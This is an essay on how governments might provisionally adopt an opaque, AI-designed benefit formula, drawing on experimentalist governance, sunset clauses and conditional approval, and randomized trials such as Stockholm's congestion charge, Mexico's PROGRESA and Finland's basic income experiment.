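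Critics call such arrangements unenforceable "soft law", but Sabel and Simon reply that hiding or falsifying information can bring severe penalties, including exclusion from valuable markets and criminal sentences. A law can also impose a harsh default to make people negotiate. The American Endangered Species Act forbids development that would damage a listed species' habitat unless there is an adequate plan to limit the harm. Whether the plan is adequate depends largely on the approval of those affected, so developers who might otherwise have ignored them have to talk to them.

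An agency may still get credit for explaining its failures well, which is a danger. In 2007 a court ended its supervision of Alabama's child welfare system, although the state had often missed a statutory deadline. For each failure, the court asked whether there was a good explanation and whether the agency had spotted the problem itself and begun a plausible correction. The county that includes Birmingham had a fifth of the state's cases, and reviewers had found the agency's work there adequate in only 57% of cases.

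### What an unexplained policy can contribute

Suppose officials from the region using the benefit formula have to answer questions from their colleagues in other regions. They can report how many claimants found lasting work, show that they considered alternatives, and explain why they preferred the formula. But they can't explain the payments it sets, which limits what other regions can learn. Regions that want to copy a success won't know which part of the formula produced it, or whether the success depended on having plenty of vacancies nearby. They would have to adopt the whole formula and see what happened.

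Sabel and Simon describe root cause analysis, in which an organisation treats an unexpected death or a near miss as a possible sign of a flaw in the whole system. Such an inquiry into the benefit formula would stop at variables nobody knows how to amend. Officials could still overrule the formula in particular cases and give their reasons, and reviewers who agreed could add an exception. Over the years, these exceptions might grow into a body of rules that people understood, even though the formula itself remained opaque to them.

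Sabel and Simon criticise experts who cannot explain their decisions. They praise school reforms that require teachers to plan and assess their work openly instead of expecting "deference to ineffable expertise". By that standard, an AI system that cannot explain its choices resembles an old-fashioned professional who asks people to trust his judgement.

But an opaque formula could still be useful when its results differ from people's judgements. Simon wants intuitive judgement and formal standards to correct each other. In Portland, Oregon, and Santa Cruz, California, officials replaced much of their informal judgement about young offenders with standard risk assessments. Fewer young people were locked up, and detention fell less disproportionately on minorities. It turned out that officials had been treating children of single parents as riskier, and that some of their criteria predicted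 reoffending or failure to appear in court no better than less discriminatory ones. Similarly, if jobcentre staff overruled the benefit formula mainly for one kind of claimant, their colleagues could ask why.

Simon thinks the correction has to work in both directions. People can question a checklist item by item, but with the formula they could show only that it had got a case wrong, not which assumption caused the error. Reviewers could reasonably accept the formula on its results for a while, provided that officials explained why they chose to keep it. The reviewers would learn less from it than from a policy whose designers could answer questions.

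### Doubts about the model

Some scholars doubt that the cycle works as described. In *A New Constitutionalism for Liberals?* (2003), a comment on Sabel's work with James Liebman about schools in Texas and Kentucky, Tushnet calls their case studies "curiously static". The studies showed that new institutions were in place, but not that one level of government was learning from another. In Utah, reviewers found problems, administrators changed the rules, and later scores improved, which partly answers his objection.

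The European evidence is more mixed. In *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a review of a later book edited by Zeitlin, Rhodes notes that scholars disagree about how common the pattern is. *An institutionalist view on experimentalist governance* argues that the EU's Cohesion Policy, which funds regional development, has the right formal structure but that something seems to be stopping experience from feeding back into policy. Fossum accepts the model as a "useful heuristic device", which is a safer claim than saying it describes how the EU works. Sabel and Simon themselves warn that organisations can adopt the forms insincerely and produce only paperwork and meetings, or use them to tighten control over staff.

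Ralston thinks Dorf and Sabel could have learned from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed that people have a lot of useful knowledge they can't put into words. A system that demands explanations may lose this knowledge. Sabel and Simon answer that tacit knowledge is hard to pass on and to test, which is true but doesn't show that people can always articulate it. Ralston also argues that Dorf and Sabel underestimate how strategically participants will act. Participants may report what suits them, and those with more money and time will have more influence. Sabel and Simon suggest neutral moderators, funding for weaker groups and limits on what participants may agree to, but admit that it will rarely be possible to tell how far inequality has affected a result.

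Continuous revision also weakens the role of the vote. Sabel and Simon say their methods blur the line between enacting a policy and implementing it. If officials and their peers revise the benefit formula every few months, the formula parliament votes on at the review date may be quite different from the one it approved. Dorf and Sabel hope that citizens will take part directly in the decisions that affect them, but few claimants will have the time, and those who do have no mandate from the rest. The simplest safeguard would be to let local reviewers change the methods while parliament keeps control of the goals and the limits on harm.

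The cycle also depends on other institutions. Utah's agency changed after a lawsuit, and its reform relied on courts and on lawyers who could challenge the state. A government that faces neither could collect the same reports and ignore them. The Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, shows that other kinds of pressure can work. Countries with very different political systems report their progress and submit to monitoring. Sabel and Simon credit the protocol's success to shared learning backed by the threat of trade sanctions.

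Tushnet asks which political coalition would support experimentalism as a general approach. Reform came largely from the top in Texas and more nearly from the bottom in Kentucky. People had reasons to support each programme, but those reasons do not give them a shared interest in the method. He compares this with American conservatives, whose constitutional theories gained ground because business groups and Republicans stood to benefit from them. He thinks experimentalists may need a national organisation to connect their scattered projects, and that their emphasis on local solutions will make one harder to build.

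## Sunset clauses and laws enacted as experiments

A sunset clause takes only a sentence giving the law's expiry date, while the experimentalists' cycle needs trained reviewers, regions to compare and courts that can put pressure on a government.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, uses historical cases to show that sunset clauses are not new. By the mid-1770s, most American colonial legislatures had committees that reported on which temporary laws to renew. Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that no generation could bind the next. Legislatures have put expiry dates on laws about bankruptcy, riots, immigration, farming and tax.

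### Who can block what

The only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law ends if nobody acts.

In the United States, repealing a permanent law or renewing a temporary one normally takes a bill that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs. If the House, the Senate or the president refuses, a permanent law stays in force and a temporary one expires, although Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of each house. During a debate on import duties in the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a repeal. Other members thought an expiry clause unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law, but James Madison's proposal to include one passed.

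Suppose the House, the Senate and the president are each as likely to want a law kept as ended, and decide independently. All three will want it kept in one case out of eight and ended in another. In the other six they disagree and the default decides, so a permanent law stays in force and a temporary one expires. The permanent law therefore survives in seven cases out of eight and the temporary law in only one. In practice they agree more often, because the same party often controls all three, and the default then matters less.

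A sunset clause matters less in a country with a single chamber controlled by the government, since the same majority can repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one. The clause mainly changes who has to act. To keep a benefit formula that expires after three years, ministers would have to find time for a bill, and their supporters would have to vote for it publicly with the formula's results available. A small coalition party that disliked the formula could let it lapse by withholding its votes, whereas repealing a permanent version would require the party to side with the opposition.

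### Expiry dates and experiments

A plain sunset clause forces a legislature to decide again, but it does not require anyone to learn anything in the meantime. This is often reasonable, because legislators also use temporary laws to fill a gap while they prepare a permanent one, or to deal with a problem they expect to be short-lived. Emergency powers, for example, should end with the emergency even if they worked well.

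Experimental legislation is a temporary law, often limited to certain places or people, that a legislature enacts to evaluate it. It therefore needs a question for the evaluation to answer and someone to carry out the evaluation. Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, treats sunset clauses and experimental regulations as separate instruments, although both make rules expire after a fixed period. She asks whether they help or harm legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know the law and rely on it. In her view, the principle does not require laws to stay the same, and some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society. A claimant on the benefit formula would face some of that uncertainty, since the claimant would know when the formula was due to end but not what would follow.

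Experiments also tend to put neighbouring towns under different rules, which is hard to reconcile with equality before the law. France dealt with this in its constitution. Article 37-1, added in 2003, allows statutes and regulations to contain experimental provisions if their purpose and duration are limited. Article 72 lets local authorities depart from national rules on similar terms, but not where this would affect the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right.

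Germany uses experimentation clauses (*Experimentierklauseln*) in ordinary statutes to allow specified departures from the normal rules so that an alternative can be tested. From 2005, one such clause let 69 local authorities run support for the long-term unemployed by themselves instead of sharing the job with the federal employment agency. The permission lasted six years. Unlike a plain sunset clause, this one also required the responsible ministry to compare the two arrangements and report to parliament before the permission expired. Parliament later made the option permanent.

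The journalist Joe Mathews argues more broadly, in *Turbulent Times Call For Experimental Law* (2026), that legal experiments around the world are creating the resilience that an uncertain era needs, but this can only be true where legislatures let failed experiments end.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Gersen's main argument is that legislators know more when a temporary law comes up for renewal than they did when they passed it, because they have seen what has happened since. Their second decision is therefore more likely to be right, provided that they use what they have learned. The benefit depends on how likely the first decision was to be wrong. If legislators were almost certainly right the first time, a second vote takes effort, gives opponents a chance to block the renewal of a good law and adds very little information. A parliament that adopts a formula it can't evaluate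 is much less certain to be right, so it has more to gain from a second vote than it would with an ordinary law.

He also argues from psychology that people tend to overestimate a danger that is new, vivid or recent, such as terrorism just after an attack, and demand that politicians do something. Politicians can seldom refuse, and sometimes the public is right. A temporary law doesn't correct anyone's beliefs, but it lets politicians act at once and put off the long-term commitment until people are calmer. The same reasoning would apply to excessive enthusiasm for an impressive new AI system.

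Temporary laws may also make lobbyists more honest. Interest groups often know more than legislators about how a law will work, and have reasons to hide the parts that hurt their case. If they must come back in three years to ask for renewal, legislators can punish those that misled them. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors fund a new company in stages and can stop at each one, though he notes that investors can usually set clearer milestones than legislators can. Under a temporary law, a company that sold a government its benefit formula would similarly have to face the same parliament again.

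Temporary laws require repeated votes, but Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws always take more effort overall. He separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort its supporters spend defending it afterwards. A temporary law is probably easier to pass, but its supporters have to pass it again to keep it. However, opponents of a three-year law have little reason to seek repeal in the second year when they can block renewal in the third. With a ten-year law, both sides will behave at first as if it were permanent. A short term therefore gives a trial policy a better chance of running undisturbed, although Congress repealed the five-year Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years.

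Gersen admits a serious weakness in his argument, which is that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary and then treat its renewal as routine. Expiry dates could then help bad policies survive. The temptation to skip careful examination would be strong with an AI-designed policy, because legislators who could not follow the design would have a respectable excuse for not trying.

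### Kysar's case against them

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that legislators usually give in to such temptations. Congress makes and enforces its own procedural rules, so it can get round them whenever the political pressure is strong enough. She recommends a presumption in favour of laws without an expiry date.

Her main evidence comes from tax. Congress measures the official cost of a tax cut over a fixed number of years, so a cut that expires partway through looks cheaper than a permanent one. In the early 1990s fewer than two dozen minor tax provisions were due to expire. A decade later there were more than a hundred, including some of the largest tax cuts in American history. When legislators set an expiry date to lower a tax cut's official cost, the date is unlikely to coincide with when anyone knows whether the policy worked.

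Kysar also argues that temporary laws increase rents, by which she means the favours that legislators can extract from groups that benefit from a law. The size of the effect isn't obvious. Suppose that a law is worth *v* a year to an industry, and that the industry values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. Then

value of a permanent law = v / (1 − δ)

value of a law lasting n years = v · (1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ).

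If δ is 0.95, a three-year law is worth about 14% as much as a permanent one, and the industry should offer correspondingly less for it. But the industry will have to pay again every three years to keep the law. Gersen, whose model this follows, concedes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long one.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) studied American states that periodically review their regulatory boards. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, published the paper. Brian Baugus and Feler Bose expected to find legislators using the reviews to extract favours, and reasoned that if those favours were valuable, party leaders would want to control the reviews. Of the 25 states with usable information, five had review committees that were more partisan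 than the legislature, four involved its leaders, and only one did both. Baugus and Bose concluded that legislators do extract some favours, but that this is not the main purpose of the reviews. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not look at whether donations rose as a review approached.

Kysar claims that temporary laws entrench current majorities, even though they are supposed to leave the next majority free. Whoever writes a temporary law decides when later legislators must return to the subject, and can choose a date that suits their own side. Gersen also recognises this power and calls it agenda control. The majority that adopted the benefit formula would choose the review date and probably also the definition of success.

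Temporary laws also make it hard to plan. A tax credit for renewable energy may fail to attract long-term investment if it could expire in two years. Under the formula, a claimant might not start a two-year course if she didn't know what she would be living on when the course ended, and the ministry would struggle to recruit staff for a scheme that might close.

Gersen and Kysar disagree less about trials than about temporary laws in general. Gersen wants a presumption in favour of expiry dates where uncertainty is high. Kysar's presumption against them is weakest for emergency and experimental laws, where she expects fewer problems. An AI-designed policy that nobody can evaluate in advance meets Gersen's condition of high uncertainty and counts as experimental for Kysar, as long as the government really intends to evaluate it.

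### Do expiry dates win over opponents?

Politicians often add a sunset clause to get a controversial bill passed. Opponents can hope the harm will be brief and know they will have another chance to fight the law. If citizens reacted the same way, a sunset clause might persuade them to try a policy they couldn't judge.

Bills with expiry dates pass more often. In a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–2009, Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel found that 13% of those with a sunset clause became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. They estimated that adding a sunset to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. It is hard to be sure the clause was responsible, because sponsors may add sunsets mainly to bills that already have a good chance, and we can't tell from the figures whose votes changed.

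*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), which cites those results, tested the idea directly in an online experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each participant read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. For example, the liberal overdose law legalised places where people could inject drugs with medical help at hand, while the conservative one increased the penalties for possession. The law either had no expiry date, ended after five years unless Congress renewed it, or had a "conditional sunset", ending after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. A computer randomly assigned each participant one of the eighteen possible versions.

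Neither kind of sunset increased support for the laws overall. Both increased support for conservative laws, largely because liberals became more willing to accept them if they would expire. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws with sunsets. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises. They warn that if legislators react the same way, frequent use of sunsets could gradually make the law more conservative.

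The finding about liberals and conservatives needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Underhill and Ayres had predicted that both groups would react alike. They had too few participants for firm conclusions about either group, and they did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. The sample was also more liberal and better educated than the country's population.

The comparison between the two sunsets matters more for provisional adoption. Making a law's survival depend on evidence won no more support than a plain expiry date. All the laws, including the permanent ones, came with a study of whether they worked, so the experiment measured the effect of the expiry terms and not of a promise to evaluate. Participants understood the purpose of a sunset, and believed that either kind would make Congress less likely to keep a failed law, but most did not change their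 minds because of it. The laws were also easy for anyone to understand. People might value an expiry date more when they have no other protection against a mistake, but the experiment did not test that.

### What happens at the review date

Scholars have written much more about what temporary laws could do than about what happens to them. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018) complained of a "dearth" of empirical studies. As a first step, he carried out his own, combining several methods to examine how legislatures use temporary laws.

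Some of the best figures on renewal come from the American states. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to make public bodies expire unless its legislature renewed them, and about half the states soon had similar laws. Auditors or legislative staff typically review a licensing board or agency every four to twelve years and recommend whether to keep, change, merge or close it. Baugus and Bose counted 505 reviews in eleven states between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures renewed 401 of the boards and laws under review and let 104 (21%) lapse. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states about 11% lapsed, and four of those states let none lapse.

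Reviews that close few boards may still be useful. Most boards may deserve to continue, and many that survive have to change. Baugus and Bose think the real purpose of the reviews is bargaining. Once a legislature has set up an agency, the governor runs it, and legislators can often threaten only to cut the whole department's budget, which nobody believes they will do. A review lets them threaten to close one board at a time. Texas made the threat credible by letting its dental board lapse when the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

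The savings from sunset reviews are uncertain. A Nevada study credited the Texas reviews with saving $27 for every dollar they cost over 27 years, but in a doctoral thesis that Baugus and Bose discuss, Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Several states have dropped sunset reviews because they took too much time and money.

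Ryan Quandt of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for state policies that it says will restore liberty through transparent and accountable government, makes much larger claims. The institute's *New Research* reports that laws putting expiry dates on agencies raised real output per person by roughly 27% to 60% over time. Quandt studied the American states from 1963 to 2022, mainly by comparing how states' economies changed after they adopted sunset laws with how other states' economies changed over the same years.

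That is hard to believe, because an economy growing at 2% a year needs twelve years to grow by 27%, and legislatures renew most of what they review. The method gives the right answer only if the states with and without sunset laws would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Many states adopted their laws in the few years after 1976, so anything else that helped those states' economies grow in later decades would appear in the results as an effect of sunset clauses.

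Quandt estimates a more modest gain of about $3,000 per person in Tennessee, where administrative rules have, since 1991, expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. He compared Tennessee with a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it before the change. Similar comparisons for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive, so the Tennessee gain could easily be due to something else that happened there. Quandt thinks sunset laws lead to a one-time removal of useless agencies and rules, not permanently faster growth.

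In 2019 Idaho's legislature did not pass the bill that customarily extended all the state's existing rules, which left them to expire. The governor told agencies to reissue only the rules they considered necessary, and later made them justify each remaining chapter over five years. By July 2026 the code was 49.1% shorter, according to the Manhattan Institute's *How States Can Cut Rules and Regulations—and Make It Stick*. The institute wants other states to do the same, and both authors used to work for the Idaho agency that dealt with the state's finances, according to the institute's *New Issue Brief*. The page count shows that changing the default can remove a great deal of law, but it doesn't measure whether Idaho was better off without it. The episode also complicates the idea that sunsets strengthen legislatures, since the governor's agencies chose which rules came back.

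### The terms of a conditional approval

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, suggests that public bodies could adopt a sunset clause when they introduce AI systems that make decisions about people. After about three years, someone would evaluate whether the system had brought the hoped-for benefits. If the results were disappointing, or the risks too great, the public body should consider abolishing it. This is weaker than an ordinary sunset clause, because the system would stay in place unless the public body abolished it. The proposal also leaves open what would count as disappointing.

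A renewal tells citizens something only if a bad policy would probably have failed. In the language of probability,

odds that the policy is good, after renewal = odds before × P(renewal if good) / P(renewal if bad).

Suppose citizens think the benefit formula is as likely to be bad as good. If a good formula has an 80% chance of renewal and a bad one 10%, renewal raises the probability that the formula is good from 50% to 89%. If the chances are 95% and 85%, because parliament renews nearly everything, renewal raises the probability only to 53%. To keep the two chances far apart, parliament needs to settle five things before the trial begins.

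1. The measures. The law should name the outcomes, the source of the data and the people it counts. Underhill and Ayres's conditional sunset required officials to certify that a law had improved the health of people on Medicaid. "Health" could mean dozens of things, and an official could choose whichever had improved. For the formula, the measures might be the share of claimants still in work a year after they leave benefits and the share who fall behind with their rent.

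2. The thresholds. Parliament might require lasting employment to rise by at least three percentage points and arrears to rise by no more than one. It should also decide what to do about an unclear result, such as an estimated gain of three points that could plausibly be anything from minus one to seven. With an ordinary policy, a good argument for why it should work might justify continuing. The formula has no such argument behind it, so an unclear result should count as a failure, or at most justify a longer trial.

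3. The evaluator. In the experiment, the federal health department would have judged its own Medicaid programme. State auditors are a better model. An evaluator needs a guaranteed budget, access to the data and the right to publish the findings well before the vote, and should not depend on the ministry or on whoever supplied the formula.

4. The default. Under one kind of conditional sunset, the law lapses if it fails its evaluation, but parliament must still vote to renew it if it passes. Under another, a law that passes continues automatically, without the second vote that a policy approved largely on trust needs. Parliament should also decide whether it may grant a short extension before the evaluator has reported, since a series of these can turn a trial into a permanent policy. A later majority could still lower the thresholds, but only by openly passing another law.

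5. What returns if the law lapses. If a lapse would leave unemployed people with no benefit at all, parliament will renew the formula however badly it has done. The law should therefore say that the old benefit comes back, and pay for keeping the staff and records that it needs. It should also cover people who are partway through a claim. The American Bankruptcy Act of 1800 did this for debtors by providing that any proceedings already under way when it expired would continue to the end.

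## Pilots, randomized trials and staged rollouts

If parliament requires the benefit formula to raise lasting employment by three percentage points, someone has to work out how many claimants would have found work anyway. Nobody can observe this, because a claimant can't spend the same three years on both the new rules and the old ones. A pilot estimates it using a comparison group of similar people who stay on the old rules. If 53% of claimants on the formula find work and 50% of the comparison group do, the best estimate is that the formula added three points.

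This subtraction doesn't depend on any theory of why the formula works. Doctors have long accepted such evidence. In the late 1940s Austin Bradford Hill ran the first formal randomized trial of a drug, streptomycin for tuberculosis. Since 1962 American law has required well-controlled investigations of new drugs. A doctor can prescribe a drug on the strength of its trials while pharmacologists still disagree about how it works.

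The comparison is reliable only if the two groups are similar. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) describes a study of American pupils who entered lotteries for places at particular schools. The winners did better than pupils who had never entered, but no better than pupils who had entered and lost, so the difference came from the kind of pupil who enters a lottery rather than from the schools. In Kenya, existing data suggested that classroom flip charts raised test scores, but a randomized trial found no effect.

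When chance alone decides who gets the formula, larger groups resemble each other more closely in age, health, motivation and every other characteristic, including those nobody has measured or thought of. That is valuable when nobody can say which of a formula's hundreds of variables matter.

A trial like this measures an average effect. A gain of three percentage points could mean that the formula helped three claimants in a hundred and hurt nobody, or that it helped ten and kept seven others out of jobs they would have found under the old rules. An evaluator can learn more by comparing claimants under the two sets of rules within groups, such as lodgers or people over 50, but she should name the groups in advance. If she tests twenty separate groups at the usual 5% level and the formula affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

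### Individuals, districts and stages

The most precise design assigns individual claimants at random. Congress allowed something similar in 1991, when it authorised the Department of Labor to require randomly chosen unemployed people to join a job-search programme. Requiring participation avoids a common source of error, since volunteers may respond to a policy differently from everyone else. But it also leaves people who object with no way to refuse.

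People can still switch out of the group they were assigned to. Alan Krueger found that in a trial of class sizes, some parents had persuaded schools to move their children into the smaller classes. Researchers usually handle this by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, which understates the effect but keeps the groups comparable.

Randomly assigning individuals gives misleading results when the two groups affect each other. A claimant on the old rules may lose a vacancy to a neighbour on the formula, which makes the formula look better than it is. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found the opposite error in studies of deworming drugs. The drugs also benefited untreated people nearby, so comparisons between individuals understated the drugs' effect.

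Assigning whole districts keeps more of this interaction within one group. Abramowicz and colleagues recommend assigning the smallest unit that minimizes contact between the groups, which for unemployment benefits would probably be a local labour market. The trial then needs many districts. If only one town adopts the formula, only one keeps the old rules, and a factory closes in either, researchers can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the closure.

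In a staged rollout every district eventually gets the policy, and the later ones serve as the comparison until they join. This is easier to defend to people who would otherwise miss out, and it suits a ministry that can't change every office at once. The order should be random, since a ministry left to choose will probably start with its best-run offices. The main drawback is that the comparison ends when the last districts join. If districts join at the start of the first, second and third years, none stays on the old rules for more than two years, so the trial can't measure the formula's effects on people after three years.

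A simple before-and-after comparison has no separate group, so it attributes to the policy the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a boom in exports. It is more convincing when the outcome was steady beforehand and the change is large and sudden, and more convincing still when the effect disappears after the policy stops. Employment seldom meets these conditions, although city traffic sometimes does.

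### How large a trial has to be

Suppose that 50% of claimants find work under the old rules and that the formula raises this to 53%. If a lottery assigns individuals, the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who find work under the old and new rules. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that a formula with no effect would produce a "significant" difference only one time in twenty. The figure 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means that the trial would detect a real gain of three points four times in five. The answer is about 4,350 people per arm.

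Parliament can learn a great deal from a trial of this size. Suppose it considers the formula equally likely to add three points or nothing, and renews it only after a significant gain. A formula that adds three points will pass 80% of the time, and one that adds nothing will pass 2.5% of the time (it will also show a significant loss 2.5% of the time). A pass raises the probability that the formula works from 50% to 97%. An argument about how an ordinary policy ought to work rarely justifies that much confidence.

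The threshold needs care because if parliament insists on an estimated gain of at least three points, a formula whose true effect is exactly three points will fail about half the time, however many people take part. And with only about 1,200 people per arm, parliament couldn't tell an estimated gain of three points from no gain.

Assigning districts takes far more people. Claimants in one district share employers, bus routes and a jobcentre, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra claimant there adds less information. Statisticians measure the likeness with the intra-district correlation, ρ, and multiply the sample by

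1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of claimants in each district. With 500 claimants per district and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is 5.99. Each arm then needs about 26,000 people, or 52 districts.

Adding people to the same districts helps very little. At this correlation, a trial needs at least 44 districts per arm even if each has a million claimants. Using smaller districts helps much more. With 50 claimants in each, a trial would need about 6,500 people per arm, spread over 130 districts.

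Rare harms are much harder to find than average gains. If the formula drives one person in 10,000 to suicide, the chance of even one such death among 4,350 people is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^4,350 ≈ 35%.

A single suicide also wouldn't show that the formula is harmful, because people on the old rules sometimes kill themselves too. If the formula doubled the rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people per arm to detect the change with the same power and significance. That is more people than many countries have on unemployment benefit. For harms this rare, investigations of individual cases may be parliament's only warning.

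### Stockholm's congestion charge

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers 10 to 20 kronor (about €1–2), depending on the time of day, each time they crossed into or out of the inner city. It then held a referendum in September on whether to bring the charge back. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, reports that traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, against a target of 10–15%. On the main roads into and out of the centre, delays fell by a third in the morning rush hour and by half in the afternoon.

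The trial had no randomly chosen comparison city. But traffic across the boundary had barely changed for about fifteen years before the trial, then dropped as soon as the charge began. It returned almost to its old level when the charge ended, and dropped again when the charge came back in August 2007. A rise in fuel prices or a weak economy is very unlikely to have followed the same timetable. The city also added bus services for the trial, but they accounted for at most 0.1 percentage points of the 22% fall.

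A computer model had forecast much of this, predicting that traffic would fall by 16% over the charging day, against a measured 20%. The predicted fall seemed unreasonably large at the time, even to the modellers, and several experts thought it unrealistic. Drivers were less accurate than the model even afterwards, failing to notice about three-quarters of the reduction in their own trips. Unlike Dewey's wearer, who knows where the shoe pinches, these drivers could learn how much their behaviour had changed only from traffic counts.

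Support for Stockholm's congestion charge fell from 43% in spring 2004 to 34% just before the trial, then rose to 53% once the trial was under way. In the referendum, 53% of valid votes were in favour, and by late 2013 support had reached 72%. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* points out that Edinburgh voted on its proposed charge before anyone could try it, and a clear majority rejected it.

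Researchers disagree about why Stockholm residents came to support the congestion charge. In *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues call the visible improvement in travel times pivotal. But *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014) finds that self-interest and belief in the charge's effects explain only a minor part of the shift. The surveys in Eliasson's overview fit the second view better. Support fell and then rose among people without cars too, and the fall before the trial was steepest among those who did not expect to pay.

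The trial's results probably mattered in Stockholm, but politicians' deals and promises made that possible. The city's Social Democratic mayor had ruled out road tolls before the 2002 election, but her party broke that promise by conceding a trial to the Greens in return for support in the national parliament. An alliance of centre-right parties campaigned against the charge and won the 2006 election, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016) and Eliasson. The alliance brought the charge back because its politicians in Stockholm had promised to follow the referendum, and it spent the revenue on a new bypass as part of a transport deal worth about €10 billion.

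Only votes in the city itself counted. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and including those votes would have produced a majority against the charge. But the municipalities that held them all had centre-right majorities, and polls there already showed that most people opposed the charge.

### Mexico's PROGRESA

In 1997, Mexico launched PROGRESA, which paid cash to very poor families and linked the payments to schooling and health care. Such cash transfers were then a new alternative to food subsidies. The programme began with 300,000 families in 6,344 localities, according to Brookings (2016).

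Researchers followed about 24,000 households in 506 localities. According to the Center for Global Development, the rollout was staged by village, with a lottery deciding which communities got the programme at once and which waited about two years, and there were four surveys at six-month intervals. Neighbours tend to be alike, so each additional household from the same place adds less information. Each village supplied fewer than fifty households on average, so the evaluation lost much less information this way than a trial with districts of 500 would.

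The comparison did disappear, though. When researchers later looked for lasting effects on young children's growth, they found none by comparing the original two groups. They found gains only against localities they had added in 2003, which had not been chosen by lottery. By then the original trial could no longer show whether the children who had waited had caught up or the new localities differed from the old ones in some other way.

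The timetable also shows that payments to the waiting communities did not depend on the trial's findings, since those communities joined on schedule. The larger decision, whether to continue the programme, came after the 2000 election, when the party that had governed Mexico for some seventy years lost the presidency. The new government kept the programme, extended it and renamed it Oportunidades in 2002.

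Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, argues that academics who had become influential officials were fundamental to this outcome. They built rigorous evaluation into the programme and persuaded politicians to keep it. On her account, the decision was political, but the people making the case had good evidence. An AI-designed policy could benefit from the same kind of evidence, but it would also need advocates willing to stake their reputations on a design they couldn't explain.

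### Finland's basic income

Finland replaced the unemployment benefits of 2,000 people with a basic income of €560 a month for 2017 and 2018. They kept the money if they found a job, and they did not have to look for one. Finland selected them at random from about 175,000 unemployed people, according to Silicon Republic, and everyone else on the benefit served as the comparison group. Participation was compulsory, which VATT, a Finnish economic research institute that helped evaluate the experiment, considers a reason to trust the results more than those of experiments with volunteers.

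Using everyone else as the comparison group is efficient when a government already keeps the records. Almost all the statistical uncertainty then comes from the smaller group. With this design, a trial of the benefit formula would need about 2,200 people on the formula, instead of 4,350, to detect a rise from 50% to 53%. But with fewer people exposed, the chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000 falls to about 20%.

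The first-year results of Finland's basic-income trial showed no increase in employment, and the final evaluation found a small one. In the World Economic Forum's *Finland's basic-income trial found people were happier* (2020), the economist Kari Hämäläinen said of the incentive to take a job, "This was a big carrot, and we can see it didn't fully work." *Basic income experiment* (2020), from Kela, the agency that ran the trial, also reports that recipients felt more financially secure and had better mental wellbeing. The employment result is more reliable because it comes from official registers, while the wellbeing result comes from surveys of people who knew they were in a famous experiment.

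Whether the trial succeeded depends on the aim. Kela's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* lists employment, income and the use of benefits as the primary objective and wellbeing as an additional one, so by its main criterion the trial was a disappointment. People who want a basic income for the security it gives could reasonably find the same results encouraging.

Neither reading could affect whether the payments continued. They stopped as scheduled on 31 December 2018, and researchers began to analyse the effects in January 2019, according to Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*. The final results came out in May 2020. The government designed the experiment well but did not arrange to have its findings in time for a decision.

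In a release from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, Olli Kangas, a research programme leader at the Academy of Finland, says the trial showed that large social experiments are possible under Finnish law.

### Randomizing law

Abramowicz and colleagues want governments to routinely run randomized trials of ordinary legal rules as well as welfare. Most randomized social experiments since the first in 1968 have tested services for poor people or the treatment of offenders. Governments have almost never varied tax or securities rules at random.

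Their main exception comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. In 2004 it set up a test of its restrictions on short selling, the practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. It sorted 3,000 companies by stock exchange and trading volume, then exempted every third one from May 2005 to August 2007. The commission did not ask for volunteers, and it could measure the effects from market data.

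They propose that any agency planning a new regulation should normally have to publish a "randomization impact statement". This would set out the predicted effects, the trial's design and results, and why those results favour the change. An agency that had not run a trial would have to say why. Good reasons would include that it needed to act urgently, that the existing evidence was already overwhelming, or that a trial could not produce any useful information.

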